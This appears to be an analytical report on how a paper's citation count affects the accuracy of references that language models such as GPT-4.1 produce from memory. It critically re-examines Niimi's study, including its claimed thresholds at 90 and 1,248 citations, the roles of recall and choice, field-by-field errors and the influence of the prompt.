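# Citation frequency and the accuracy of references written by language models

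## Why a paper's fame could affect what a model remembers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write scholarly references without looking anything up. Some of these references are exact, some contain errors, and some describe works that do not exist. Models reproduce references to highly cited papers more accurately than references to rarely cited ones. They also cite famous papers more often than human authors do, and the two findings may or may not have the same cause.

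In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) gives one example of success and one of failure, both from OpenAI's model GPT-4.1. When asked for papers on vision transformers, a family of image-recognition models, GPT-4.1 cited "Swin Transformer: Hierarchical Vision Transformer using Shifted Windows" with all eight authors in the right order and the correct year, conference and page range. It failed when Niimi asked for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently they buy, how often they buy and how much they spend. GPT-4.1 offered a 2010 article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers.

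This article does not exist, but many of its parts are real, including the journal. Two of the four surnames, Chitturi and Raghunathan, belong to researchers who wrote a real paper together on product preferences. The title starts with "RFM and CLV: Using", the opening words of the title of a 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee, but GPT-4.1 followed them with "customer data" instead of "iso-value curves".

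A reference describes one work in a bibliography by its authors, title, year, venue (the journal or conference), volume and pages. Each of these is a field. The marketing article is an invented reference, since it matches no existing work. A garbled reference points to an existing work but has one or more fields wrong, for instance the right title with the wrong journal. GPT-4.1 wrote both examples from memory, meaning without a search tool or supplied documents. Many current systems search before they answer, which can catch such errors, but output from memory shows what the model itself has retained from training.

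A language model has no stored bibliography to consult when it writes a reference. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large body of text, by adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a high probability to whatever word comes next. The model then writes by picking one likely word after another. References are easy to continue this way because they follow a similar pattern of names, year, title, journal and numbers. A model can learn that pattern from millions of references without having learned any particular one. "Customer data" is a far more common phrase in marketing than "iso-value curves", so a model that had learned the real title only weakly would plausibly write the more common phrase instead. This explanation is reconstructed from the finished output. Niimi infers the blending from the resemblance between the invented reference and the real works, and did not examine the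 model's probabilities.

There is also a mathematical argument that some invention is unavoidable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) considers arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts, and models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text. If many such facts occur exactly once in the text, many others of the same kind probably never occur in it, and such a model has to give some probability to statements that are not in the text, most of which will be false. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as an example. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, one should expect a model that has only been pretrained to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

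*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* exempts references from its argument because they tend to occur more than once in training data. This is true of the popular papers people usually encounter, but much less true of papers in general, about half of which have at most one citation. Repetition removes one reason for errors, but a second or third occurrence does not guarantee accurate recall, and the exemption leaves open how many a model needs.

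### Citation count as a stand-in for repetition

Repetition is how often a piece of information occurs in the training corpus. Outsiders cannot measure it for GPT-4.1 because OpenAI has not published the corpus. But they can look up a paper's citation count, which is the number of later works that cite it in a given database on a given date. Niimi uses this count as a proxy for repetition.

Every paper that cites a work prints the reference again in its own bibliography, so a work with 1,000 citations has about 1,000 printed copies of its reference, in various styles. Famous titles also appear in blogs, teaching materials and online discussions. Training corpora contain all these kinds of text. Niimi notes in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), an extended version of the study, that the corpus for Meta's LLaMA model included research preprints and posts from question-and-answer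 sites alongside ordinary web pages. Because corpora draw on such varied sources, Niimi prefers the citation counts in Google Scholar, which covers preprints, conference proceedings and technical reports more broadly than Web of Science or Scopus.

Citation counts are the weakest proxy for how often a paper appears in the training data when the paper is recent. GPT-4.1's training data end in June 2024, and Niimi collected the citation counts in October 2025. Those sixteen months hardly matter for a paper from the 1970s. But a machine-learning paper from the spring of 2024 could have had a dozen citations when the training data ended and a thousand when Niimi looked it up, and the training data would include none of the later ones.

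Access to papers also affects how often a reference appears in training data. Developers gather this data largely from the open web, so in fields where most journals are behind a paywall, the bibliographies that repeat a reference may never be included. Five hundred citations in such a field probably put fewer copies of the reference in the training data than five hundred in machine learning, where authors post most papers for free. Blog posts that praise a famous paper seldom give its page numbers, so they repeat only part of the reference.

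A paper's citation count also depends on the database. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) compares the counts in two open databases, OpenAlex and Crossref, for 120,323 papers on transportation. The two agree exactly for about 25% of the papers. OpenAlex has the higher count for roughly 59% and Crossref for about 7%, while the rest lack a count in one of the databases. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) adds that OpenAlex may undercount famous AI papers because it lists different versions of the same paper separately. These differences have little effect on comparisons within one database, since a paper that ranks high in one usually ranks high in another. They do affect exact thresholds, so a claim that models know every paper above 1,000 citations applies only to the database that supplied the counts.

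That caution matters because some researchers make claims of this form. Memorization is the ability to reproduce a training text word for word or nearly so, and a threshold is a level of repetition or citation at which recall is said to change in kind, not just in degree. Niimi reports such thresholds, along with a general rise in accuracy with citation count. We would expect this rise if more-cited papers appear more often in the training data, but it doesn't prove that they do, since much-cited papers may be easier to reproduce for other reasons, such as a short author list or a distinctive title.

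### How unequal citation counts are

Very few papers are famous. Nature's *The top 100 papers*, from 2014, counted some 58 million items in the Web of Science, of which 14,499, or about one in 4,000, had more than 1,000 citations. The most cited was a 1951 paper by the biochemist Oliver Lowry on measuring protein in a solution, with more than 305,000 citations. HuffPost reported the breakdown of the same data by order of magnitude. The figure below for 100 to 999 citations is what remains after subtracting the other groups from the total.

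| Citations | Natural logarithm | Items in the Web of Science |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined | about 25 million |
| 1 to 9 | 0 to 2.2 | 18 million |
| 10 to 99 | 2.3 to 4.6 | 13 million |
| 100 to 999 | 4.6 to 6.9 | about 2 million |
| 1,000 or more | 6.9 and above | about 15,000 |

More recent figures are similar. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science, counts about 11,300 papers with more than 2,000 citations among some 64 million since 1970. The imbalance also appears on a small scale. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) covers 1,046 papers from a Brazilian computer-science conference, where the median paper has 2 citations and the mean is 6.5. The most-cited 1% account for 27% of the citations.

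Citation counts this lopsided are hard to plot or average because a few papers dominate. Researchers therefore usually use the logarithm of the count. On the natural-log scale, 100 citations become 4.6 and 1,000 become 6.9, and every tenfold increase adds 2.3. If accuracy rises in a straight line against the logarithm, going from 10 citations to 100 improves it as much as going from 100 to 1,000, although the second step takes ten times as many new citations. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers have to drop uncited papers or add one to every count. Dropping them removes a large part of the literature, and probably the part that models recall least accurately.

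### The Matthew effect and cumulative advantage

Long before language models existed, sociologists were asking why recognition accumulates to a few people and papers. The tendency of those who already have recognition to receive more of it is known as the Matthew effect. The sociologist Robert K. Merton named it in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after the verse in Matthew's gospel in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, who repeatedly said that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. This happened when a famous and an obscure scientist wrote a paper together, and when they made the same discovery independently.

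Merton also suggested that a finding becomes more visible when a high-ranking scientist presents it. Readers have to be selective, and he cites research showing that any one chemist reads only about half of 1% of the articles in chemistry journals. The interviews are suggestive evidence at best. Merton found the laureates more credible because they were describing an advantage that they themselves enjoyed, but nobody had checked whether the contributions they compared were equal.

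The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), turned the idea into a model and applied it to papers. Cumulative advantage means that each success raises the chance of the next one, so a paper with many citations is more likely to gain another than a paper with few. In Price's simplest version, every paper is an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each red ball drawn counts as a citation and is put back with one more red ball. The chance of drawing red is 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one citation, 3/4 after two, and (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n. Drawing a black ball ends the process for that urn. Of N urns, on average N/(n + 1) reach at least n citations. So out of a million urns that start out identical, about half a million get no citations and about a thousand get 999 or more.

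In Merton's version, the obscure also lose what little they have, whereas in Price's urn model, going uncited does not change a paper's odds of being cited later. Price also left room for merit. He supposed that peers judge a new paper soon after it appears, and that this first burst of citations usually determines how often it is cited later. The shape of real citation data cannot show how much is due to luck and how much to merit. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) notes that no single distribution fits all fields, and warns against treating a good fit as evidence for the process that produced the data.

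In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) surveyed 9,380 authors about references in their own papers and showed a random subset of them how often others had cited those works. Among works in the lower half of the citation ranking, seeing the count lowered respondents' ratings of quality, significance and novelty. Because the respondents who saw the counts were chosen at random, the counts themselves must have caused the drop. However, respondents had already cited the works, so the experiment shows an effect on judgement and provides only indirect evidence of an effect on citing.

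### Recall and choice

Famous papers could be over-represented among a language model's real references for two reasons. The model may reproduce their references correctly more often (the recall effect), or it may select these papers more often to begin with (the choice effect).

Suppose a model names 50 famous papers and 50 obscure ones, and gets 90% of the famous references and 30% of the obscure ones right. A researcher who discards every reference that doesn't match a real work is left with 60, of which 45 (75%) are to famous papers. The model chose evenly, but the remaining list makes it look as if it strongly prefers famous papers. A second model that names 75 famous papers and 25 obscure ones, and gets 60% of each group right, would also be left with 45 famous references and 15 obscure ones.

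| | Famous: named | Famous: correct | Obscure: named | Obscure: correct | Famous share of correct references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even choice, unequal recall | 50 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 75% |
| Uneven choice, equal recall | 75 | 45 | 25 | 15 | 75% |

The two effects multiply. The ratio of famous to obscure papers among the correct references equals their ratio among all the papers named, times the ratio of their success rates. This is 1 × 3 in the first row and 3 × 1 in the second. If a model named famous papers twice as often as obscure ones and was three times as likely to get their references right, the ratio would be six to one, and about 86% of its correct references would be to famous papers.

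Whether a reference list samples papers evenly depends on what it is compared with. Only one item in 4,000 has more than 1,000 citations, so a list in which half the papers are that famous is far from representative of the literature. Human bibliographies are unrepresentative too, if only because a paper with 1,000 citations appears in 1,000 of them. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test of automated literature reviews, reports that the works in its human-written reference lists have a median of 31 citations and a mean of 478. The measured size of citation bias, the tendency to cite papers with higher citation counts than a stated comparison group, therefore depends heavily on the group and on whether one compares medians or means.

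The worked example also assumes that researchers know which papers the model's references were meant to name, which they seldom do. They can trace a garbled reference back to a real paper and look up its citation count. An invented reference has no citation count and may not correspond to any one paper, as with the marketing article assembled from several. Researchers therefore discard invented references, but they need them to tell the two effects apart. One way around this is to have the model choose from a list of real papers, so that its choices no longer depend on what it can recite.

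## One hundred references from GPT-4.1

The Swin Transformer reference is one of 100 that Niimi collected from GPT-4.1 and checked by hand. Niimi first described them in a preprint in October 2025. *Hallucinate or Memorize?* (Niimi, 2025) analysed the same references in more detail that November, and an extended version followed in 2026. All three versions report that GPT-4.1's references were more accurate for papers with more citations. They also claim that GPT-4.1 had memorized, almost word for word, the references to papers with more than about 1,000 citations. The published numbers support the first claim much better than the second.

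### Twenty topics, five papers each

Niimi chose 20 active topics in computer science, including transformers (the network design behind most language models), diffusion models (which generate images) and retrieval-augmented generation (in which a model looks up documents before it answers). Staying within one discipline made the citation counts easier to compare. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 to name five papers on each topic. In trial runs, longer lists consisted mostly of invented works, and the model began to break the required output format.

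Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers and gave it a template to fill in for each reference. GPT-4.1 could leave a field empty if it was unsure, but it could not decline to name a paper, and Niimi acknowledges that this encourages invention. For tabular transformers, which apply the transformer design to data in tables, GPT-4.1 invented a paper called "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data" and gave it four authors, a year and a journal, but no volume or page numbers.

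The template also contained a sample year, 2023, which may explain some of the wrong years in GPT-4.1's references, as may the request for recent work. Niimi prints four garbled references to well-known papers next to the correct versions. GPT-4.1 dated all four 2023, although the papers are from 2020 to 2022. Four cases are weak evidence, however, and GPT-4.1 got the year of the Swin Transformer paper right.

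Niimi then looked up each reference in Google Scholar, relying mainly on the title to decide whether the paper existed. A reference scored 2 if everything in it was right, 1 if the paper existed but some details were wrong, and 0 if the paper didn't exist. Of the 100 references, 15 scored 2, 68 scored 1 and 17 scored 0.

A score of 1 covers everything from a single wrong page number to a reference in which only the title is right. To tell such cases apart, Niimi also measured how closely each reference to a real paper resembled the correct one. The measure relies on Sentence-BERT, a small language model that turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. One can picture each list as an arrow. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, a and b:

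cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Arrows that point the same way give 1, and arrows at right angles give 0. The Swin Transformer reference scored 0.995.

Cosine similarity is an imprecise measure of a reference's accuracy, because a wrong page number hardly changes the meaning of a text. GPT-4.1 got only the title of the survey "Self-supervised learning: Generative or contrastive" right, but the similarity was still 0.829. For the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, it got the title and the first six authors right, yet the similarity was slightly lower, at 0.816. A third reference scored 0.798 even though its co-authors, venue, volume and pages were wrong. Niimi concludes from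 it that only values close to 1 indicate successful reproduction.

### More-cited and less-cited halves

The first test splits the 100 references at the median citation count, which was 818. On the scale from 0 to 2, the more-cited half averaged 1.245 and the less-cited half 0.725. The difference is 1.02 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is large by the usual conventions.

But the test includes the 17 invented references, which have no citation counts, and Niimi does not say what count they were given. If it was zero, all 17 automatically went into the less-cited half, each with a score of 0. The comparison would then partly reflect the invented papers' lack of citations.

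The published averages of 1.245 and 0.725 fit groups of 49 and 51, since 61/49 is 1.245 and 37/51 is 0.725. They cannot come from two groups of 50, because the scores in each group have to add up to a whole number. The totals of 61 and 37 add up to 98, which is also the total for 15 correct and 68 garbled references, and the same groups reproduce the published test statistic of 5.12.

The 49 references in the more-cited group scored 61 in total. If each had scored 1, the total would have been 49. Each correct reference adds a point to that and each invented one subtracts a point, so the group had 12 more correct references than invented ones. Since only 15 references in the whole sample were correct, four combinations of correct and invented references are possible. Niimi does not report the counts below, which are calculated from the published figures.

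| More-cited group: correct / garbled / invented | Less-cited group: correct / garbled / invented | Gap in average score, real papers only |
|---|---|---|
| 12 / 37 / 0 | 3 / 31 / 17 | 0.16 |
| 13 / 35 / 1 | 2 / 33 / 16 | 0.21 |
| 14 / 33 / 2 | 1 / 35 / 15 | 0.27 |
| 15 / 31 / 3 | 0 / 37 / 14 | 0.33 |

At least 14 of the 17 invented references therefore fell in the less-cited half. When only real papers are counted, the gap between the averages shrinks from 0.52 to between 0.16 and 0.33, and Cohen's d drops from 1.02 to between 0.41 and 0.92. The first row, which has the smallest gap, seems the most likely, since entering zero citations for every invented work would produce it.

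Leaving out the invented references may understate the effect. GPT-4.1 may have produced some of them because it had retained too little about an obscure real paper, which is the kind of failure the hypothesis predicts. The comparison of halves is therefore weak evidence for the size of the effect, although more-cited papers do better in all four rows.

### Similarity and the logarithm of citations

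The second test avoids this problem by using only references to real papers. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count, with a correlation of 0.75, where 0 would mean no straight-line relation and 1 a perfect one. Niimi fitted this line, in which c is the citation count and ln the natural logarithm:

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln c

On this line, similarity rises by about 0.20 for every tenfold increase in citations. The line accounts for 56% of the variance. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.75 is about 0.64 to 0.83. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because GPT-4.1 produced the references in batches of five, and references in the same batch may resemble each other. A correlation this strong is still very unlikely to be due to chance, which makes it the best evidence in the study.

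Niimi gives the sample size as 81, but 15 correct and 68 garbled references make 83. Two real papers may have been left out because they had no citations and zero has no logarithm, but this is a guess. Two missing references would not change the correlation much unless they were extreme cases.

The October preprint also compares average scores by topic. GPT-4.1 did best on image-related topics such as vision transformers and diffusion models, and much worse on retrieval-augmented generation and on LoRA, a method for adapting large models with little compute. Niimi attributes this to the topics' popularity. The ranking is not very reliable, because each topic has only five references and changing one from garbled to correct raises the average by 0.2. LoRA is also a well-known topic, but it is recent, and most papers about it had had little time to collect citations before GPT-4.1's training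 data ended. Low repetition could therefore still explain the low scores.

### The threshold at 90 citations

A straight line cannot show a threshold, so Niimi also fitted a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. This required rescaling the similarities so that the lowest in the sample became 0 and the highest became 1. The fitted curve is:

rescaled similarity = 1 / (1 + e^(2.360 − 0.523 × ln c))

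The curve reaches its midpoint of 0.5 where ln c is 2.360 / 0.523 = 4.51, or 91 citations. Niimi rounds this to 100 in the October preprint and to 90 in the later versions, and takes it as the point where GPT-4.1 begins to shift from composing references out of likely words to recalling particular references.

However, every logistic curve has a midpoint, whatever the data. The midpoint would be evidence of a threshold only if the curve rose steeply there, and this one doesn't. It rises from 0.1 at 1.4 citations to 0.9 at about 6,100, a roughly 4,460-fold increase in citations. To rise that much within a single doubling of citations, it would need a slope of about 6.3 instead of 0.523. The slope is uncertain because the sample is small, but the published p-value of 0.003 suggests a 95% interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.87. Even with a slope of 0.87, the same rise would take about a 160-fold increase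 in citations.

The midpoint, at 91 citations, is an inflection point only on a logarithmic axis. Plotted against the plain citation count, the same fitted curve is steepest at the first citations and keeps getting flatter, so the first few dozen citations bring more improvement than the next few dozen.

### The threshold at 1,248 citations

Niimi took the higher threshold from a cluster in the plot, not from the logistic curve. The similarities appear to bunch together close to 1 once ln c reaches about 7, or 1,100 citations. The least-cited paper in this cluster, a 2021 paper on deep learning for tabular data, had 1,248 citations, and Niimi used that number as the threshold. GPT-4.1 reproduced this paper's reference with a similarity of 0.996. Above the threshold, according to Niimi, GPT-4.1 recalls references "nearly verbatim". A threshold chosen this way depends on which papers are in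 the sample, and another five papers per topic could easily have moved it by hundreds of citations in either direction.

Both fitted curves are still well below 1 at this point.

| Citations | Logistic curve (rescaled similarity) | Straight line (similarity) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 91 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 1,248 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 75,567 | 0.97 | 1.12 |

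At 1,248 citations, the straight line's value is 0.76, lower than the 0.798 of the reference with the wrong co-authors, venue, volume and pages. This does not refute the threshold by itself, since neither curve fits the data perfectly. The line passes 1, the highest possible similarity, at about 19,900 citations, and the logistic curve would smooth over a sudden jump because it can only approach 1 gradually. But if there is a jump at 1,248, the individual references above that count should be nearly perfect, and many are not. The four errors that Niimi prints in full all concern papers with more than twice that many citations.

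| Citations | Paper | Similarity | What GPT-4.1 got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,613 | Self-supervised learning: Generative or contrastive | 0.829 | Everything except the title |
| 3,143 | Switch Transformers | 0.864 | Most authors, year, journal, volume, pages |
| 12,218 | Retrieval-augmented generation | 0.816 | Last author, year, venue, volume, pages |
| 19,612 | Generative adversarial networks | 0.914 | Title, year, volume, issue, pages |

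Judging by the reconstructed counts, such errors were common. At most 15 of the 49 references in the more-cited half were entirely right, and at least 31 were garbled. Some of the garbled references may be to papers with between 818 and 1,248 citations, but it is unlikely that most of them are.

Niimi explains the error at 19,612 citations as interference between memories. GPT-4.1 gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which combines the name of a famous method with wording typical of a survey. Several much-cited papers and surveys on the method have similar titles. The second half of the title also appears in "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives", a well-known 2013 survey co-written by Yoshua Bengio, the last author in GPT-4.1's reference. If interference is the right explanation, a high citation count can't guarantee accurate recall,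 because famous papers tend to have similar titles to other famous papers.

The same reference also shows how much depends on the scoring. Its title matches no existing paper, so under a strict application of the title rule it would have counted as invented and scored 0. Niimi instead treated it as a garbled reference to the real paper, which seems reasonable because the authors and the journal are right. Under the stricter reading, the similarity analysis would have left out an error about one of the most famous papers in the sample.

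GPT-4.1's successes with famous papers are also impressive. It named all 12 authors of the original vision-transformer paper, which had 75,567 citations, and the similarity was 0.999. But a reference can score that high and still be incomplete. For the paper that introduced GPT-3, with 56,858 citations, GPT-4.1 listed the first six authors and the last one but left out the other 24. The similarity was 0.998, and Niimi counts the reference among the examples of perfect recall. Some citation styles shorten long author lists this way, although they mark the gap with dots. GPT-4.1 may well have learned the shortened list from bibliographies.

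Niimi's other evidence for the threshold is that the points scatter less around the fitted line as citations increase. The variance of the residuals (the distances from the line) falls from 0.039 in the least-cited third of the references to 0.021 in the middle third and 0.012 in the most-cited third. The pattern is real, but a gradual improvement would also produce it, because similarity cannot exceed 1 and the points have less room to spread out as they approach that limit. Even in the most-cited third, the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.11, which is a lot of scatter for references that GPT-4.1 has supposedly memorized.

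### One model and a sample that it chose itself

GPT-4.1 picked all the papers in the study, and it mostly picked famous ones. Of the 83 real papers, between 46 and 49 had more than 818 citations. It may have named the few little-cited papers in the sample because it had retained more about them than about other papers with equally few citations. If so, GPT-4.1 would do worse on a random selection of little-cited papers, and the true relation between citations and accuracy could be steeper than the fitted line. The study doesn't measure how often GPT-4.1 would get the reference of an average paper with 50 citations right. To find out, one would have to select the papers first and then ask for their references.

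In the extended version, Niimi responds to the objection that 100 references are too few by saying that checking them by hand limited the sample, and that the effects were still large enough to be statistically significant: a Cohen's d of 1.02 for the halves, a correlation of 0.75 between citations and similarity, and a correlation of 0.667 between citations and the number of correct fields in garbled references. This is a good answer for the general trend. Cohen's d depends heavily on the invented references, but the two correlations do not depend on them. The answer is less convincing for the thresholds, because a sample large enough to show that accuracy rises with citations can still be far too small to show where, or whether, the rise changes in kind.

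Niimi also concedes that the thresholds may be different in other models. In reply to the objection that one model is not enough, the extended version cites a later experiment with 1,000 references. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (Niimi, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash invented references in that experiment too. So the problem is not peculiar to GPT-4.1, but the experiment relies on the threshold from GPT-4.1 and does not locate one in either of the newer models. When a model assigned a much-cited conference paper to the wrong journal, Niimi argued that the model should have memorized a reference with so many citations, and so must have distorted something it knew. GPT-4.1's errors above 1,248 citations make that inference unsafe, because a model can also get a famous paper wrong through poor recall.

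If there is a cut-off, it probably depends on the size of the model. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked the answers with SourceVerify, an automatic service that one of the researchers co-founded. In a test, the service agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings and never passed an invented reference as real. For ten models of known size, the researchers then looked up the citation counts of the papers whose references had passed, including references with minor errors. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version and 589 for a variant of that version with further training.

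Half of the papers that the smallest of these Llama models recalled had fewer than 2,419 citations, so these medians are not thresholds. Smith and colleagues also left failed references out of this comparison, so they can't rule out a jump within a single model. But larger models evidently recall less-cited papers, so a figure such as 1,248 could at best apply only to GPT-4.1, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed.

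In the November preprint, Niimi describes two phases separated by a transition, with references that have more than 1,248 citations recalled "deterministically". The later, extended version keeps both thresholds but places references on a continuum from pure invention to verbatim recall. It adds that different parts of the same reference can fall at different points on that continuum.

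## Which parts of a reference go wrong first

Niimi checked seven fields in each of the 68 garbled references to see which parts GPT-4.1 gets right first. References to more-cited papers had more correct fields, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.667. Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 learns titles and first authors early and venues and numbers late, and that publication years remain "essentially unlearned". Other studies broadly support this order, but the result for years is probably due in large part to the wording of the prompt.

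### Seven fields in 68 references

Niimi reports the correlation between each field's accuracy and the logarithm of the citation count. The approximate 95% intervals below were calculated for this report from the sample size, using the standard formula.

| Field | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.602 | 0.42 to 0.73 |
| Co-authors | 0.567 | 0.38 to 0.71 |
| First author | 0.504 | 0.30 to 0.66 |
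| Journal | 0.373 | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Pages | 0.305 | 0.07 to 0.51 |
| Volume | 0.252 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| Year | 0.038 | −0.20 to 0.27 |

These correlations show how closely a field's accuracy follows citation count, not how many citations a paper needs before GPT-4.1 gets the field right. Co-authors have a higher correlation than first authors, although GPT-4.1 gets first authors right at lower citation counts. Niimi uses moving averages to work out the order in which GPT-4.1 learns the fields as citations increase. Accuracy for titles and first authors climbs steadily from fairly low citation counts. For co-authors and journals it stays near zero until about 1,000 citations, and volume and pages remain unreliable even for famous papers. The sample is too small to rank journal, pages and volume, because their intervals overlap too much.

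The scoring also makes some fields easier to get right than others. A first author was correct if the surname and initials matched, but the co-author field was correct only if every name that GPT-4.1 gave was right. If the model got each name right 95% of the time, it would get a list of seven co-authors right only 70% of the time. Titles had a separate advantage because Niimi relied mainly on them to decide whether a paper existed. Most references with badly wrong titles would therefore have counted as invented and been left out of this analysis.

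### Why titles may be easier than page numbers

Niimi's explanation is that titles and first authors appear more often in training text than volume and page numbers, which are found almost only in reference lists. This fits the observed order, but Niimi did not count how often each field occurs in any corpus.

The same order could arise because some parts of a reference are easier to predict than others. Titles mostly use words common to their topic, and the prompt named the topic. But knowing that a paper is about generative adversarial networks doesn't help a model predict that it starts on page 139. So even if a model had seen a title and a page range equally often, it would probably do better on the title.

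Reference lists also contain mistakes that a model could learn. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) compares published references in computing-education research with the publisher's records and reports 225 errors in the author field. Most were omitted authors, sometimes from the middle of the list. A model that leaves out a co-author may therefore be reproducing mistakes in its training data.

### The year in the prompt

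According to Niimi, GPT-4.1 usually generates a plausible year from the period when research on the topic was most active, rather than recalling the year of the particular paper. The exceptions are a few landmark papers whose dates it has memorized.

But a correlation near zero doesn't show that the years were wrong. If GPT-4.1 got the year right for 80% of papers at every level of citation, the correlation would also be zero. Niimi does not report how many of the 68 years were right. An appendix to the first preprint lists the year, title and first author among the fields that GPT-4.1 tended to reproduce exactly in garbled references.

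Leaving out the 15 entirely correct references also lowers the correlation. If GPT-4.1 got everything else about a famous paper right, the reference stayed in the analysis only if the year was wrong. If half the years in the garbled references were right, regardless of citations, adding back the 15 correct references would make year accuracy 62% to 66% in the more-cited half of the sample and 50% to 54% in the less-cited half, depending on how the correct references were split between the halves. The other fields' correlations would probably rise too.

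A bigger problem is that the prompt asked for "recent" papers and used 2023 as its sample year. GPT-4.1 gave 2023 in all four printed error cases. The template also put the year before the title, so GPT-4.1 had written only the authors before it had to give the year. If the prompt pushed it towards 2023 for famous and obscure papers alike, the accuracy of the years would depend mainly on whether a paper was from 2023. Papers from 2023 had little time to collect citations, so the correct years would be mostly among less-cited papers. This could cancel out a real tendency to date famous papers correctly.

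The wrong year seems to have affected the volume numbers as well. GPT-4.1 placed the paper on generative adversarial networks in volume 66 of Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Volume 63 came out in 2020, so volume 66 belongs to 2023. It placed the Switch Transformers paper in volume 36 of the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, which is also from 2023. The volumes it gave for the other two papers fit 2023 too. GPT-4.1 had apparently learned how these publications number their volumes and gave numbers that matched the year it had already written. The low correlation for volume may therefore also be partly a result of the prompt.

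If the model guessed the year from the topic, as Niimi proposes, the years should differ between topics. The four error cases cover four topics but are all dated 2023, which is better explained by the prompt. However, the prompt didn't determine every year, since GPT-4.1 correctly dated the GPT-3 paper 2020.

In the later experiment with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, Niimi kept 2023 in the template but asked for "famous" articles instead of "recent" ones. The four outputs printed from that experiment are dated 2020 or 2021. This suggests the word "recent" mattered more than the sample year, although four examples from newer models are too few to be sure. Running the original prompt again with a different sample year, and without "recent", would test this directly.

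### Papers with several versions

Many computer-science papers exist as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, each with its own year, venue and page numbers. A model that combines details from two versions will get fields wrong even if it has learned both versions well.

The correct year can be hard to determine, as with the survey on self-supervised learning. Niimi's correct reference lists it under 2021, in volume 35 of IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering. The article went online in 2021, but volume 35 is from 2023. GPT-4.1's answer of 2023 counted as an error even though it matches the printed issue. The match was probably a lucky guess, since GPT-4.1 named the wrong journal.

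The template's wording, "name of the academic journal", may have caused some errors too. GPT-4.1 assigned the paper on retrieval-augmented generation to a journal, although it appeared at NeurIPS. But it also assigned Switch Transformers, which appeared in a journal, to NeurIPS.

When Niimi later required journal articles only, GPT-5.2 presented conference papers as journal articles in 9.2% of its references when it reasoned before answering, and in 2.8% when it did not. One reference produced with reasoning gave the right authors, title and year for a conference paper on forecasting, but the wrong venue, volume and pages. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the requirement and cited conference papers as conference papers. GPT-4.1 does not reason before answering either, so the word "journal" in its template probably had a limited effect.

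### The order in other models and disciplines

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave the models each paper's title and first author and asked for the full reference. Their prompt contained no sample year, and they accepted the details of any published version they could find. The models searched the web for 97% of the references, so the results do not measure memory alone.

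| Field | Correct, popular papers | Correct, little-cited papers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 10.4 |
| Venue | 97.4% | 88.0% | 9.4 |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 18.3 |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 17.0 |
| Volume | 89.8% | 82.5% | 7.3 |
| All authors' surnames | 87.4% | 77.0% | 10.4 |
| Issue number | 74.1% | 71.5% | 2.6 |

The table leaves out titles and first authors because the models received them in the prompt. Page numbers and the DOI, a permanent identifier for a document, lost the most accuracy when papers were little cited, which is consistent with Niimi's view that arbitrary numbers need the most repetition. But the year was the most accurate of these fields, and it was more accurate for popular papers. Search may have supplied many of the years, and little-cited papers may be harder to find online. Even so, the pattern in GPT-4.1's years doesn't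 hold for every model and prompt.

The errors also tended to occur together. When the year was wrong, the venue was wrong in 87% of cases and the DOI in 91%. A single mistake, such as choosing the wrong version of a paper, can cause several errors, and counting them separately makes them look like separate failures of memory. However, most flawed references had only one or two wrong fields. For a well-known paper on social circles in online networks, Gemini 3 Flash got everything right except the pages, which it gave as 539–547 instead of 548–556. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the model had retained the paper's length but not its position in the volume. A model that had only learned the usual length of papers at that conference could make the same error.

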